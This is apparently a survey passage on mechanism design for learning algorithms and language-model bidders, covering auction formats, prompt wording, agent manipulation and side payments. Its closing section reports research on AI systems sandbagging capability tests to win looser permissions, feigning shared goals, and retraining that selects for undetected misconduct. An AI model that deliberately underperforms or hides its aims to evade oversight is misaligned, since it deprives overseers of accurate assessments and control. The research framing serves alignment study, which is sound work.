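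Learning can also be very slow when one player's best action depends on what the others have already learned. *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* (Wu, Xu and Yao, 2022) illustrates this with a market for used cars. Good, medium and bad cars are equally common, and buyers value them at $1,000, $500 and $0 but cannot tell them apart. Buyers therefore learn not to pay more than the average of $500. Owners of good cars will not sell for that, so they leave, and the average value of the remaining cars falls to $250. Owners of medium cars want at least $400, so they leave next.

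Each stage can begin only after the previous one has affected the payoffs, and a learner's record of earlier rounds delays it further. Wu and colleagues prove that standard no-regret algorithms may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the size of the game if they see only noisy payoffs from their own actions. They also design an algorithm that gradually forgets old results and finishes much faster. A strategy-proof mechanism avoids such chains because honesty is best whatever the others have learned. Strategically simple mechanisms, such as the price cap, do not fully avoid them, since the seller can learn the right price only after the buyer has learned which offers to accept.

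### Whether a clock would help

No published experiment seems to have used algorithms that learn only from payoffs to compare a clock auction with a sealed-bid auction. *Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Auction Simulations* (2020) includes an open auction, but each program bids just once, and the second sees the first one's bid. Zhu and colleagues compared the two formats, but with language models, which can read the rules.

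The likely effect of a clock depends on what the algorithm learns about. If it chooses a quitting price before the auction and sticks to it, the clock changes nothing, because each quitting price earns exactly what the same sealed bid would have earned. The same bids are therefore tied in the same rounds.

An algorithm could instead learn separately at each price whether to stay or quit. Obvious dominance assumes that a bidder who stays will quit at the right time later, but an untrained algorithm may not. Suppose an item is worth $10, the price is $6, and the only remaining rival is equally likely to quit at $7 or at $15. If the algorithm has not yet learned to quit, staying earns $3 half the time and loses $5 the other half, for an average loss of $1. It may therefore learn to quit at $6. Once it has learned to quit at $10, staying at $6 earns $1.50 on average. The algorithm therefore has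 to learn what to do at high prices first, but it may seldom reach them if it has already learned to quit at $6. The clock auction fails Zhang's test of action dominance for the same reason.

A clock auction doesn't give bidders better feedback than a sealed-bid auction either. In both, the winner pays the highest rival bid or quitting price, so it can work out what its other bids would have earned. Suppose a bidder with a value of $10 quits too early, at $6, against a single rival. It learns only that the rival was willing to go at least that high, just as it would by losing with a sealed bid of $6. If the seller reported that the minimum bid to win was $8, the bidder would know that bidding its true value would have earned $2. An ordinary clock auction never reveals this minimum, because it ends before the winner has to quit.

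A clock auction does not break the ties in the example with values of $10 and $5 either. If the stronger bidder always stays in past $5, the weaker one earns nothing at any price below $5, whether it stays or quits. A person who understands the auction can tell from obvious dominance that staying is safe, but an algorithm that sees only payoffs gets the same payoff from both choices.

A learning algorithm should benefit more from a mechanism in which the right choice is strictly better in every case and no later decision can spoil it. With a fixed posted price below the item's value, for example, the algorithm needs to try accepting and refusing only once each. The same is true when participants pick prizes in turn, if the algorithm keeps a separate record for each set of remaining prizes. If the algorithm instead had to submit a ranked list of four prizes, it would have 24 possible lists,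 and the prize it got from each would depend on the algorithm's place in the order and the lists of the participants ahead of it.

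## Language models as participants

Unlike a program that learns only from payoffs, a large language model reads the rules of a mechanism before it acts, so the wording of the rules can help or mislead it. Its training text also includes many explanations of the second-price auction, so it may bid correctly from memory rather than by reasoning about the rules.

In *Engineering Simplicity* (September 2026), Zhu and colleagues tested whether changes that economists devised for people, such as replacing a sealed-bid auction with a clock auction, also improve language models' decisions.

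### Sealed bids and clocks

In each auction, three model bidders competed for one item. Each bidder's private value was a whole-dollar amount drawn at random from $0 to $49. The sealed-bid auctions used the usual second-price rule. In the clock auctions, the price rose from zero in steps of 50 cents, and at each step each model said whether it wanted to stay in, without learning when its rivals had quit. Zhu and colleagues chose four older models because stronger ones make too few mistakes to study. The table shows how far the average bid was from the bidder's value.

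| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.5 too low | $0.1 too low |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $1.6 too low | $1.2 too low |
| GPT-4o | $3.3 too low | $0.5 too low |
| Gemma 3 27B | $5.3 too low | $0.3 too low |

All four models did better with the clock, and Gemma, which was worst with sealed bids, improved most. Some sealed bids missed by $10 to $20, and the clock mostly got rid of these large errors.

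The averages understate the sealed-bid errors because high and low bids cancel out. Claude's sealed bids were only 50 cents too low on average, but they missed by about $2 in one direction or the other. The clock auction stops before the winner quits, so we can't see how high the winner would have gone. Losing bidders do quit, and for every model they did so within about $1.20 of their values on average.

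People in second-price auctions mostly bid too high, whereas these models mostly bid too low. The short plans the models had to write before each bid may explain why. The most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense if winners pay their own bids but not if they pay the second-highest bid. GPT-4o seems to have bid the same way whatever the payment rule. It planned to bid below its value in 66% of its plans for first-price auctions, 68% for second-price auctions and 60% for third-price auctions, and its bids averaged between 82% and 88% of its value in all three.

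Li's agent would not make this mistake, because she can tell a first-price auction from a second-price one. The clock may therefore help these models for a reason other than the one in Li's theory. A model that bids to leave a profit margin can still quit a little early, and some did. But when the price is $20, it must choose whether to give up an item worth $34, and the prompt makes clear that quitting earns nothing.

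The clock also replaces the choice of a number with a series of yes/no questions, which may be easier whether or not the right answer is obvious in Li's sense. In Berlin, people got about half the benefit of a clock auction when a clock just replayed their sealed bids. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; revised September 2026) tried something similar with models. It kept the sealed bid but told the model to treat it as the price at which it would drop out of an imaginary auction with a rising clock.

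This description cut GPT-4o's average error from 11.8% of the average honest bid to 6.2%. In separate auctions, a real clock cut it from 10.7% to below 1%. Deciding live therefore seems to have mattered a lot for GPT-4o, although it added little for experienced people in Berlin. With the imaginary clock, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell only from 8.1% to 7.1%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 5.0% to 9.3%.

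### How closely models resemble people

Shah and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether cheap simulations could replace laboratory experiments. They reconstructed human behaviour from summary statistics because published studies rarely include every bid, so the human figures below are approximate. Each figure is the average error as a percentage of the average bid that theory recommends. "Related" values are affiliated, which means they tend to be high or low together.

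| Format | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, independent values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Clock with exits hidden, related values | 5.8 | 0.5 | Too few bids | 1.3 | No bids |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Clock with exits shown, related values | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | Too few bids | No bids |

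The three older models have difficulty with roughly the same auction formats as people do. First-price auctions are the hardest for all three models, and clock auctions are easier than sealed-bid auctions wherever there are enough bids to compare. Of the ten possible pairs of formats, eight have the same order of difficulty for GPT-4o as for people. This evidence is limited because there are only five formats and some of the clock results rest on fewer than 50 bids.

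The models' errors differ from people's in size and usually in direction. In Kagel and Levin's second-price auctions, about 92% of people's untruthful bids were too high. Of the models' bids that missed by more than 2%, 81% of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were too low. Only Claude's errors were mostly too high, like people's. A small model, Llama-3-8B, made very large errors in every format and ranked the three sealed formats in the opposite order to people.

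A designer might therefore use models like GPT-4o to guess which of two auctions people will find harder, but not to predict revenue. Advice written for people may also not suit models. A warning about paying too much addresses the usual human mistake of overbidding, but it could lead most of these models, which already bid below their values, to bid even lower.

### Why the matching results are harder to read

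Zhu and colleagues also tested deferred acceptance with four students and four schools. The schools' priorities allowed the obviously strategy-proof version, which uses yes/no questions. The prompt gave the model the student's true preference order, so an honest answer only required copying it. The prompt also included information about which schools most applicants seemed to favour, which an honest student should ignore.

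When the models submitted lists, Zhu and colleagues measured the error as the share of the six possible pairs of schools that were in the wrong order. The error was about 6% for Claude, 8% for Gemini, 1% for GPT-4o and 3% for Gemma. When the models answered yes/no questions, it was zero for all four.

The zero is misleading because a student who answers yes/no questions reveals very little of her ranking. Suppose Ana prefers school Y to W. The administrator first asks whether W is her favourite, and she wrongly says yes. She goes to W at once, and her error counts as zero because the record contains only one school and so has no pair to put in the wrong order.

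Zhu and colleagues therefore checked each decision. Claude got 16 of 194 wrong, or 8.2%, mostly by turning down the student's favourite school. Gemma got 3 of 210 wrong, Gemini none of 179, and GPT-4o none of 188. These rates can't be compared with the error rates for lists, because swapping two neighbouring schools on a list gets one pair in six wrong, while a student answering questions may make only one decision, which is either right or wrong. So Claude's rates of 8.2% with questions and 6% with lists don't show whether the questions made it more or less honest.

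A fairer comparison would count how often a student ended up at a worse school than she would have got by reporting her preferences truthfully. Bó and Hakimov dealt with a similar problem in their experiment with people by checking lists only down to the university the subject received. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether the obviously strategy-proof version of deferred acceptance helps language models.

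### What a few extra sentences can do

Changing the text is easier than changing the procedure, and it avoids the measurement problem because the model still submits one bid or one list. Zhu and colleagues tried twenty changes to the auction instructions on the four older models. The table shows the average size of the error for eight of these changes, counting overbids and underbids alike.

| Text added or changed | Error before | Error after |
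|---|---|---|
| Your bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| An outline of what happens if you win and if you lose | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Your "price to win" is the highest bid by anyone else | $3.20 | $3.55 |
| What do you expect the others to do? | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| What do the others think you will do? | $3.16 | $3.87 |
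| Everyone is rational, and everyone knows it | $3.16 | $2.13 |
| Act like someone who dislikes risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |

The first text includes the key fact in the proof that honest bidding is dominant. The outline describes the two possible results and then gives the same fact. The outline was even more effective, but it is hard to tell whether setting out the cases helped or the models just needed that fact.

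Telling a model to consider the worst case did not help noticeably, because these models mostly bid too low and the worst case in this auction gives them no reason to bid more. If a bidder values the item at $10, the worst result of bidding either $10 or $4 is to gain nothing. Considering the worst case can rule out a bid of $12, which might lose money.

Asking the models about the other bidders made their bidding worse. An honest bidder doesn't need to predict rival bids, and a model that predicts them may try to act on the prediction. The text about everyone being rational is an exception, but it also asks whether there is a strategy that all rational bidders would settle on, which hints at the answer. It also made the models write less about their opponents.

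Instructions about risk made the models bid worse, which suggests that giving a model a personality can have unintended effects. Telling the models to be cautious changed their bids, even though bidding truthfully in a second-price auction is best for cautious bidders too. Telling them to seek risk was no better, and led Claude to overbid by $8.40 on average.

These effects are less certain than they appear in the table. The first two improvements are statistically significant on their own, but not after correcting for the twenty texts tried. The harm from the first question about opponents is still significant after that correction, but not under a stricter check that treats each of the four models as one observation.

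Added text had similar effects in deferred acceptance. Including the sentence "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate" and a short explanation cut the average error in the lists from 4.2% to 0.2%. Asking the models to plan for a rejection from their first choice raised the error to 7.8%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model that does not recognise that honesty is safe will use the extra thinking to second-guess its true order. This does not easily explain why asking the models to plan for two rejections raised the error less, to 5.1%. GPT-4o and Gemma accounted for most of the added error. Asking what the other students would do or expect also made the lists less accurate on average.

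### Better bids without better reasons

Zhu and colleagues found that models bid much closer to the bidders' values after reading that a bid decides whether the bidder wins and not what it pays, but the models' written plans did not explain the bids any better. The researchers searched the plans for certain phrases, such as a correct statement of the payment rule. After the models read the explanation, none of their 600 plans repeated its point, and the share of plans that stated the payment rule correctly went from 3.9% to 2.8%.

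Other texts changed the models' plans but did not clearly improve their bids. The instruction to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2% to 43%. An instruction to look for dominated bids led the models to mention dominance in a fifth of their plans. A designer who judged the texts by the models' explanations would have kept these instructions and rejected the text that improved bidding.

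When a plan named an amount, the model almost always bid that amount or something close to it, but the plans rarely gave a reason for the amount. Some reasoning probably went unrecorded, because the prompt asked for no more than 50 words and a phrase search can miss a paraphrase. Zhu and colleagues also had another model read a sample of the plans with a looser standard, and it found an explanation of why honesty is safe in only 2.7% of them.

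Gonczarowski and colleagues found the opposite pattern in people, whose understanding of deferred acceptance improved much more than their behaviour did. Models can also fail to act on beliefs they have stated. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini what it expected its opponent to do in small games. The model would have earned more by acting on its stated beliefs in 8.5% of trials in games with two actions, and in 28.1% in games with three.

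### Models that can prove the result

Zhu and colleagues also ran the auctions with four stronger models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini. Their average error was about 3 cents when they read the usual description of a sealed second-price auction. Many of their plans consisted mainly of a formal argument that honest bidding is dominant, including 55% of GPT-5's and 43% of Sonnet 5's, compared with at most 1.2% for any of the older models. The helpful texts did not change the error, which was already so small that a clock auction could barely reduce it.

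The one large failure came with the "price to win" text, an accurate menu description of a second-price auction that does not contain the words "second-highest". Sonnet 5 had been bidding its exact value. When given this text, it bid well below its value, with an average error of $8.70.

Sonnet 5's plans show that it went wrong by using the best strategy for a first-price auction, which it derived correctly. In that auction, each of n bidders should bid (n − 1)/n of her value, or two-thirds when there are three bidders. Values in the experiment averaged $24.50, so a bidder who always followed this formula would miss by about $8.20 on average. Sonnet 5 must therefore have made the same mistake nearly every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected.

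In Gonczarowski and colleagues' auction experiment, some people misread a similar description in the same way. Sonnet 5 is unusual in that it made no mathematical errors after the misreading. More careful reasoning would not have helped it, because it had already misunderstood the rules.

Strong models also had some trouble with clock auctions. When the instructions described the values as independent, Sonnet 5 quit an average of $0.49 from its value, about one step of the clock. The average error was $2.12 when the instructions described the values as related, even though each bidder still knew its own value exactly. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini stated the dominant strategy instead of going through the clock price by price, so there were no bids to record. A designer could let such a model name its quitting price in advance, but this would turn the clock auction back into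 a sealed-bid auction.

Beyond these four, nobody seems to have compared clock auctions with sealed-bid auctions on other recent models. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) tested several, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, but in a repeated market where they have to find profitable prices, so its results are weak evidence about honest bidding. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two Llama models in a strategy-proof sealed-bid auction. One bid its exact value in all 30 trials, and the other did so in only one. The first model had looked less honest in an earlier run because the software recorded a number from its reasoning as its bid.

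### Matching rules that models play honestly

Near-perfect bidding in the second-price auction may be weak evidence of how models behave under other rules, because that auction is a standard textbook example. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested five matching rules, three of them strategy-proof. Five model applicants competed for five places, and each submitted a ranked list. They knew everyone's preferences, which gave them the best possible chance of finding a lie that would help them. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2, with GPT-5.2's extra reasoning switched off.

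Under random serial dictatorship, 99% to 100% of the models' preference lists were honest. This rate is far higher than people's, even though the mechanism is not obviously strategy-proof when participants submit lists. Close to 100% of lists were also honest in most of the markets that used deferred acceptance. Under the old Boston rule, where a false list can help, the models often submitted one, and those that did frequently got a better place, so they were evidently responding to incentives, at least in part.

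Top trading cycles did not fit this pattern. In the version for school places, students in effect trade the priorities they hold at different schools. Honesty is a dominant strategy, yet only about 70% to 90% of Gemini's lists were honest in most of these markets. Its lists were honest more often under a variant of deferred acceptance that is not strategy-proof. This variant identifies students who briefly hold a place, cause someone else's rejection and later lose the place, then cancels their claims to those places and runs the procedure again. GPT-5.2's lists were usually honest more often under top trading cycles than under the variant.

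A mechanism that makes people more honest does not always do the same for models. In an earlier experiment by Cerrone and colleagues, about 70% of people were honest under the variant and 55% under ordinary deferred acceptance. In the same two markets, Hoshino and colleagues' models were more honest than people under both rules, but they were honest less often under the variant (87%) than under ordinary deferred acceptance (95%).

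Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the models failed to follow the more complicated rules or followed them and then overthought their lists. GPT-5.2 was also less honest when the instructions described jobs and companies than when they described schools or nurseries, although the markets were mathematically identical.

### A crutch or a safeguard

These results are consistent with two views of how obvious strategy-proofness helps language models. It may compensate for weak reasoning, in which case models will stop needing it as they improve. Or it may guard against misreading the rules, a mistake that even strong models can make.

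The auction results mostly support the first view. The model that bid worst improved most with the clock auction, and models that could prove which strategy was dominant improved very little. The serial dictatorship results also support it, since recent models rarely made the mistake that people often make with lists.

But the strong models may have succeeded partly because they recognised a famous problem. Hoshino and colleagues noticed that their models sometimes named the mechanisms and their dominant strategies, although the instructions did not. Gemini 2.5 Flash bid within 12 cents of its value in ordinary second-price auctions but misreported its preferences under top trading cycles, whose procedure is less familiar.

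Evidence from other games is mixed on how much recognizing the game matters. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models played the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated almost every time, whatever the payoffs, when the moves were named Cooperate and Defect. When the moves were named Circle and Square, they mixed the two. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), disguising the rules of tic-tac-toe and Nim changed the models' play very little, and the models often worked out which game it was.

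The second view rests mainly on Sonnet 5's failure. Sonnet 5 can reason case by case, so it does not have the limitation that obvious strategy-proofness was meant to address. It was wrong about which game it was playing, and Li's theorem concerns an agent who is unsure of that. But the theorem covers only games with the same possible outcomes, so it does not apply to confusing a sealed second-price auction with a first-price one, and does not guarantee that a clock auction would have prevented Sonnet 5's mistake.

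A clock auction probably still would have helped, because the formula for first-price bids has no obvious use when a bidder is deciding whether to stay in at $20. But nobody has given Sonnet 5 an equally confusing description of a clock auction, and its larger errors with related values show that wording can matter there too. A much simpler remedy would be to state that the winner pays the second-highest bid.

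Current models therefore have little need for obviousness in well-known auctions described in the usual way. The case for it as a safeguard is stronger when the rules are new or the description is unfamiliar, but the evidence is one bad result from one model and a smaller one from another. Li's "+X" auctions would be a good test because he designed them to be unfamiliar and they have both sealed-bid and clock versions. If strong models bid truthfully in both versions under several different wordings, the safeguard would look unnecessary. If they made mistakes mainly in the sealed-bid version, designers would have a reason to use the clock version even for models that can prove theorems about auctions.

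## Software that acts for a user or has aims of its own

A program that bids for an advertiser uses whatever figures the advertiser enters. If it plays the mechanism honestly, its bids match those figures, but the figures may be false. The advertiser therefore faces a strategic choice before the mechanism starts, and a designer who makes honest play easy for the software does not necessarily make honesty attractive to the advertiser.

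### Misinforming one's own agent

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) treats the choice of which figures to give a software agent as a game between users. Each user enters her figures once. The agents, which are no-regret learners, then play many rounds using those figures, and each user receives her average payoff, calculated from her true figures.

In their simplest example, one user's agent chooses top or bottom and the other's chooses left or right. The first user's true payoffs are as follows.

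| First agent's move | Second agent plays left | Second agent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 3 |
| Bottom | 2 | 4 |

Bottom is the first user's dominant strategy. The second user prefers right against top, where right gives him 4 and left gives him 3, and he prefers left against bottom, where left gives him 1 more than right. If both users enter their true payoffs, the first agent learns to play bottom, the second learns to play left in response, and the first user earns 2 per round.

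Now suppose she tells her agent that top and left together are worth 5 to her instead of 1. Her agent now prefers top against left and bottom against right, so it has no dominant strategy. No pair of fixed moves is stable, because one agent always wants to switch. Over many rounds, the frequencies of their moves approach the one mixture in which neither agent can do better by its own figures. The second agent is indifferent when the first plays top half the time. The first is indifferent when the second plays left with probability q, where

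5q + 3(1 − q) = 2q + 4(1 − q),

which gives q = 1/4. By her true payoffs, the first user now averages 2.5 when her agent plays top and 3.5 when it plays bottom, or 3 overall. The more she exaggerates, the less often the second agent plays left, and her average approaches 3.5.

Her lie helps her because it changes what the other agent learns. If her agent always played bottom, the other agent would learn to play left, but when hers often plays top, the other mostly plays right, which she prefers whatever her own agent does. She is in effect a Stackelberg leader, a player who commits to a strategy before the other player chooses. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a user with a dominant strategy gains by misinforming her agent whenever a Stackelberg leader in her position would do better than she does by telling the truth, provided she can misstate enough of her payoffs. She only has to describe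 the strategy she wants to commit to as if it were dominant.

The second user cannot gain by lying while the first is truthful, because the first user's agent plays bottom whatever his agent does. Once she lies, he should tell his agent that the outcome (top, left) is worth almost 4 to him. The agents then nearly always play top and right, and the users earn about 3 and 4, which is more than each would have earned if both had told the truth.

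In other games, all the users end up worse off when they misinform their agents. Suppose two firms sell the same product, each unit costs $30 to make, and the price in dollars is 60 minus the firms' total output (an example rescaled from Kolumbus and Nisan). If both firms enter their true costs, each agent learns to produce 10 units and each firm earns $100 per round. If one firm enters $22.50 instead, its agent produces 15 units, the rival's agent cuts back to 7.5, and the lying firm earns $112.50. But when both firms choose their false figures strategically, each enters $24, produces 12 units and earns $72.

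### Whether an obvious format keeps users honest

In the example with four payoffs, bottom is dominant but not obviously dominant, because bottom can pay as little as 2 and top as much as 3. Making bottom obviously dominant would not remove the first user's reason to lie. If top and right together paid her 1.5 instead of 3, bottom would be obviously dominant, since it would pay at least 2 and top at most 1.5. She would still earn 2 per round by telling the truth. If she told her agent that top and left together were worth 12, the second agent would play left only a fifth of the time. She would then average 1.4 when her agent played top and 3.6 when it played bottom, or 2.5 overall.

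Top is a bad move in every round her agent plays it, but it keeps the other agent playing right in the remaining rounds. Obvious dominance concerns a single play of the game, with no later rounds to influence.

Only one player in this example has a dominant strategy, so the mechanism is not strategy-proof. If every other agent has a strictly dominant strategy and learns it, a user gains nothing by misinforming her own agent, because the others will play the same way whatever she tells it. This does not hold in second-price auctions, where many bids give an agent the same payoff, so losing agents may settle on bids below their values. In a companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan found that users have reason to misstate their values to their agents in second-price auctions but not in first-price auctions.

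Suppose a user values each item at $8 and her only rival values it at $10. If both tell their agents the truth, her agent soon stops winning. If she tells her agent $12 instead, it becomes the stronger bidder and the rival's agent starts to lose. If the rival's bids then fall to an average below $8, she makes a profit on items she would not otherwise have won.

A clock auction would not reliably prevent this, because it leaves the same bids tied if the agents choose their quitting prices in advance. A series of clock auctions is also not obviously strategy-proof as a whole. A bidder who quits today might lead her rivals to leave tomorrow's item to her, whereas she might win nothing on either day if she stays in.

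A simpler program that does not learn would remove the incentive to lie. If every bidder's program just stays in the auction until the price reaches the figure its user entered, entering one's true value is a dominant strategy. But it is not obviously dominant, even though the auction is obviously strategy-proof for the program, because the user chooses a single number in advance, as in a sealed-bid auction.

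### Agents that pay each other

Users can also influence other people's agents by paying them. In the model of *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, each user first chooses a payment policy, which specifies how much her agent will pay each of the others after each round, depending on what they all did. The agents, which are no-regret learners, then play many rounds and count the payments as part of their payoffs.

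A user can gain by having her agent pay another agent, even where she can't gain by misinforming her own. In one prisoner's dilemma, two agents earn 1 each if both defect. If only the first user's agent defects, it earns 6 and the other earns nothing. (The paper's payoffs are a third of these.) Defecting is strictly dominant for both agents, so neither user gains by misinforming her own agent. But the first user can have her agent pay the other slightly more than 1 for cooperating. The other agent then learns to cooperate while hers keeps defecting. She earns just under 5, and the other user earns just over 1.

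The paper proves that second-price auctions are unstable in this sense. With any number of bidders whose values all differ, some user gains by introducing payments. When the users' payment policies are in equilibrium, the bidders may keep almost all the value of the items, and the seller's average revenue falls towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

Such payments can be very small. If the two agents' values are fixed at $10 and $5, the weaker agent gains nothing from any bid up to $5. If the stronger agent pays it one cent to bid zero, zero becomes strictly its best bid. The stronger agent then wins at a price of zero, so its user pays one cent instead of up to $5.

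The seller could try to break the ties in favour of honesty with the lottery that Aggarwal and colleagues proposed. But if she runs it in 1% of rounds, as in the earlier example, the weaker agent loses only about 0.6 cents per round on average by bidding zero instead of $5, so a payment of one cent still covers the loss. She could run the lottery more often, but she would sell more items to the wrong bidder, and the stronger agent could afford to pay much more than a cent.

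First-price auctions do somewhat better. Users of mean-based learners also gain from payments in these auctions, but with two bidders the seller's revenue stays above zero in equilibrium.

A clock auction does not solve the problem, because Li's guarantee against coalitions does not cover side payments. Suppose the stronger agent offers the weaker one a cent to quit at the opening price. The worst case of staying, which is getting nothing, is now worse than the best case of quitting, which is getting the cent, so honest bidding is no longer obviously dominant. If the clock shows when bidders quit, the stronger agent can also check that the weaker one did what it was paid to do.

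The same difficulty can arise in any obviously strategy-proof mechanism where one participant's choice affects what another gets. When people pick items in turn, for example, the second person can pay the first to leave her the item she likes best. The paper proves that with two players, such payments leave both at least as well off as they would be without them. But in an auction, the seller bears the cost, and she is not one of the players. If she instead offered goods at a fixed price and had enough for everyone, no buyer would have a reason to pay another to stay away.

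The model assumes that users know each other's payoffs and keep their payment policies fixed long enough for the agents to learn. It shows that zero revenue is possible but does not predict how often real bidders would achieve it.

### An AI system with unknown aims and abilities

Users choose the aims of these learning agents, but an AI system may come out of training with aims that its developer did not intend and cannot observe. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies how a designer should deal with such a system when she is also uncertain about what it can do.

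In their model, an agent's type includes the actions it can carry out, its payoff from each outcome, its beliefs about the state of the world, and how much it will later learn about that state. The interaction has four steps.

1. The agent reports a type, which may be false.
2. The mechanism recommends a plan, which specifies an action for each piece of information the agent might receive.
3. The agent privately receives its information and takes any action it is capable of.
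4. The agent gets its own payoff from the outcome plus a reward, which can depend on its report, its action and the state. A reward of minus infinity represents a prohibited action.

A report can be any behaviour the designer uses to make later decisions, such as a test score, an interview or conduct during a trial period. Misreporting therefore includes sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and pretending to share the designer's goals.

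The model assumes that agents can hide abilities by deliberately failing tests, but cannot fake abilities they lack. C(t) is the set of types that type t can pass for. If t can pass for t′ and t′ can pass for t″, then t can also pass for t″. Tests do not reveal preferences, so an agent can claim any preferences as long as it has the abilities of the type it claims to be.

Bergemann and colleagues support the first half of the assumption, that an agent can appear less capable than it is, with experiments in which language models deliberately did badly after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. The second half, that an agent cannot appear more capable than it is, depends on the quality of the test, since an agent might find the answers. Developers may also be able to expose some hidden abilities, for example by adding a little noise to the model. This would reduce the number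 of types the agent can imitate.

Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for this setting. Whatever a designer can achieve with one round of messages, she can also achieve by asking the agent for its type and recommending a plan it is able to carry out, with rewards that make honesty and obedience its best choice. For an agent of type t, this requires

average of [u(a) + r(t, a)] ≥ average of [u(d) + r(t′, d)]

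for every t′ in C(t) and every way d of choosing among the actions it can take. Here a is the action the designer recommends after an honest report, u is the agent's own payoff and r is the reward. The condition also covers an agent that lies and then disobeys, such as one that pretends to be weak and later uses its full abilities.

The proof follows that of the ordinary revelation principle, but it also has to account for the limits on what an agent can claim. An agent that can pass for t′ could already have sent t′'s messages in the original mechanism, so the new mechanism gives it no additional ways to lie.

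### When a capable system would fail a test on purpose

Bergemann and colleagues apply the model to permissions that depend on test scores. Suppose the right size of an action is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The AI system will learn the right size but prefers one that is larger by a fixed amount, its bias. The designer's loss is the square of the error. She can limit her loss by capping the size of the action, but a low cap also prevents the system from taking a large action when one is needed. If she knew the system's ability and bias, her best cap would be the smaller of its ability and 100 minus its bias.

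The table simplifies their model to two equally likely systems, a weaker one that can manage actions up to 80 and a stronger one that can manage 100.

| Bias of the weaker system | Bias of the stronger system | Best caps if the designer knew which she had | Best caps she can achieve with a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 60 and 90 | 60 and 90 |
| 10 | 40 | 80 and 60 | 71 for both |

In the first case, the stronger system has no reason to fail the test, because passing gets it a looser cap. The weaker system would also prefer the looser cap but cannot pass. The test therefore works as well as observing the system's type directly.

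In the second case, the stronger system would fail on purpose to get the cap of 80. The designer's best option is to set a single cap of about 71 and ignore the score. Bergemann and colleagues prove the same pattern for a continuous range of abilities. A test achieves the ideal result if bias falls as ability rises, and is useless if bias rises too. A designer who does not know which is true of her systems cannot tell whether a low score comes from a weak system or from a strong one failing on purpose.

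### If the system reasons imperfectly

Bergemann and colleagues assume that agents maximise their average payoff without error. When there are several agents, they assume that each also has beliefs about the others' types, about the others' beliefs, and so on without limit. They offer these assumptions as a benchmark for later theories of simplicity, and acknowledge that present AI systems may not have such elaborate beliefs.

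One of their mechanisms shows how demanding this can be. Two agents each receive a signal, high or low. In the good state, which has probability one half, both signals are high. In the bad state, one is high and the other is low. The human wants both agents to act only in the good state, but each agent always prefers to act. The mechanism cancels this preference and forbids any action the human does not want, so the agents care only about a score based on their two reports. The scores below are nine times those in the paper.

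| Agent's report | Other agent reports high | Other agent reports low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 7 | 1 |
| Low | 9 | −9 |

An agent with a high signal should believe that the other's signal is high with probability 2/3. If the other agent is honest, reporting high earns 5 on average and reporting low earns 3, so honesty is best. But honesty is not even dominant, since reporting low is better whenever the other agent reports high. An agent that misjudges the probability, or doubts the other's honesty, may lie. Bergemann and colleagues prove that scores of this kind can implement any feasible rule if different types always hold different beliefs about the other agents and the rewards can be large enough. The designer must know those beliefs to set the scores.

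The test with caps of 60 and 90 is much less demanding. Passing gives the stronger system every option that failing would, and more, so passing is dominant whatever the system believes about the state. But passing is still not obviously dominant. If the system passes and the right size is 100, it wants 110 and can do only 90, whereas if it fails and the right size is 0, it can do exactly the 10 it wants. Passing would be obviously dominant if the system learned the right size before choosing whether to pass, but a developer who tests a system before deployment cannot use that order. Obvious dominance is probably too strict a standard here, since a system needs little skill to see that more options cannot hurt it.

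The order of moves could still matter for systems that reason imperfectly. Under this model's revelation principle, all procedures with the same equilibrium outcome count as equally good, just as clock and sealed-bid auctions do under the ordinary principle. But if an agent cannot reason case by case, a designer would again have to compare the procedures themselves.

Imperfect reasoning can also help the designer. A system that does not connect its test score with its later permissions has no reason to sandbag. *Imperfect recall*, where an agent forgets some of what it has seen or done, can help in a similar way. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* finds that when a principal cannot commit to how she will respond to a test, testing helps her only if the agent has imperfect recall. Li's definition of obvious dominance, by contrast, assumes that players remember their own moves.

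But a system may behave strategically without understanding the situation. Bergemann and colleagues point out that if developers retrain systems whenever they detect misconduct, the behaviour that survives may be the misconduct they fail to detect. Making the rules easier to understand would not prevent this. The designer would have to change which behaviour training rewards, or enforce limits such as the caps, which restrict what a system can do regardless of how well it reasons.
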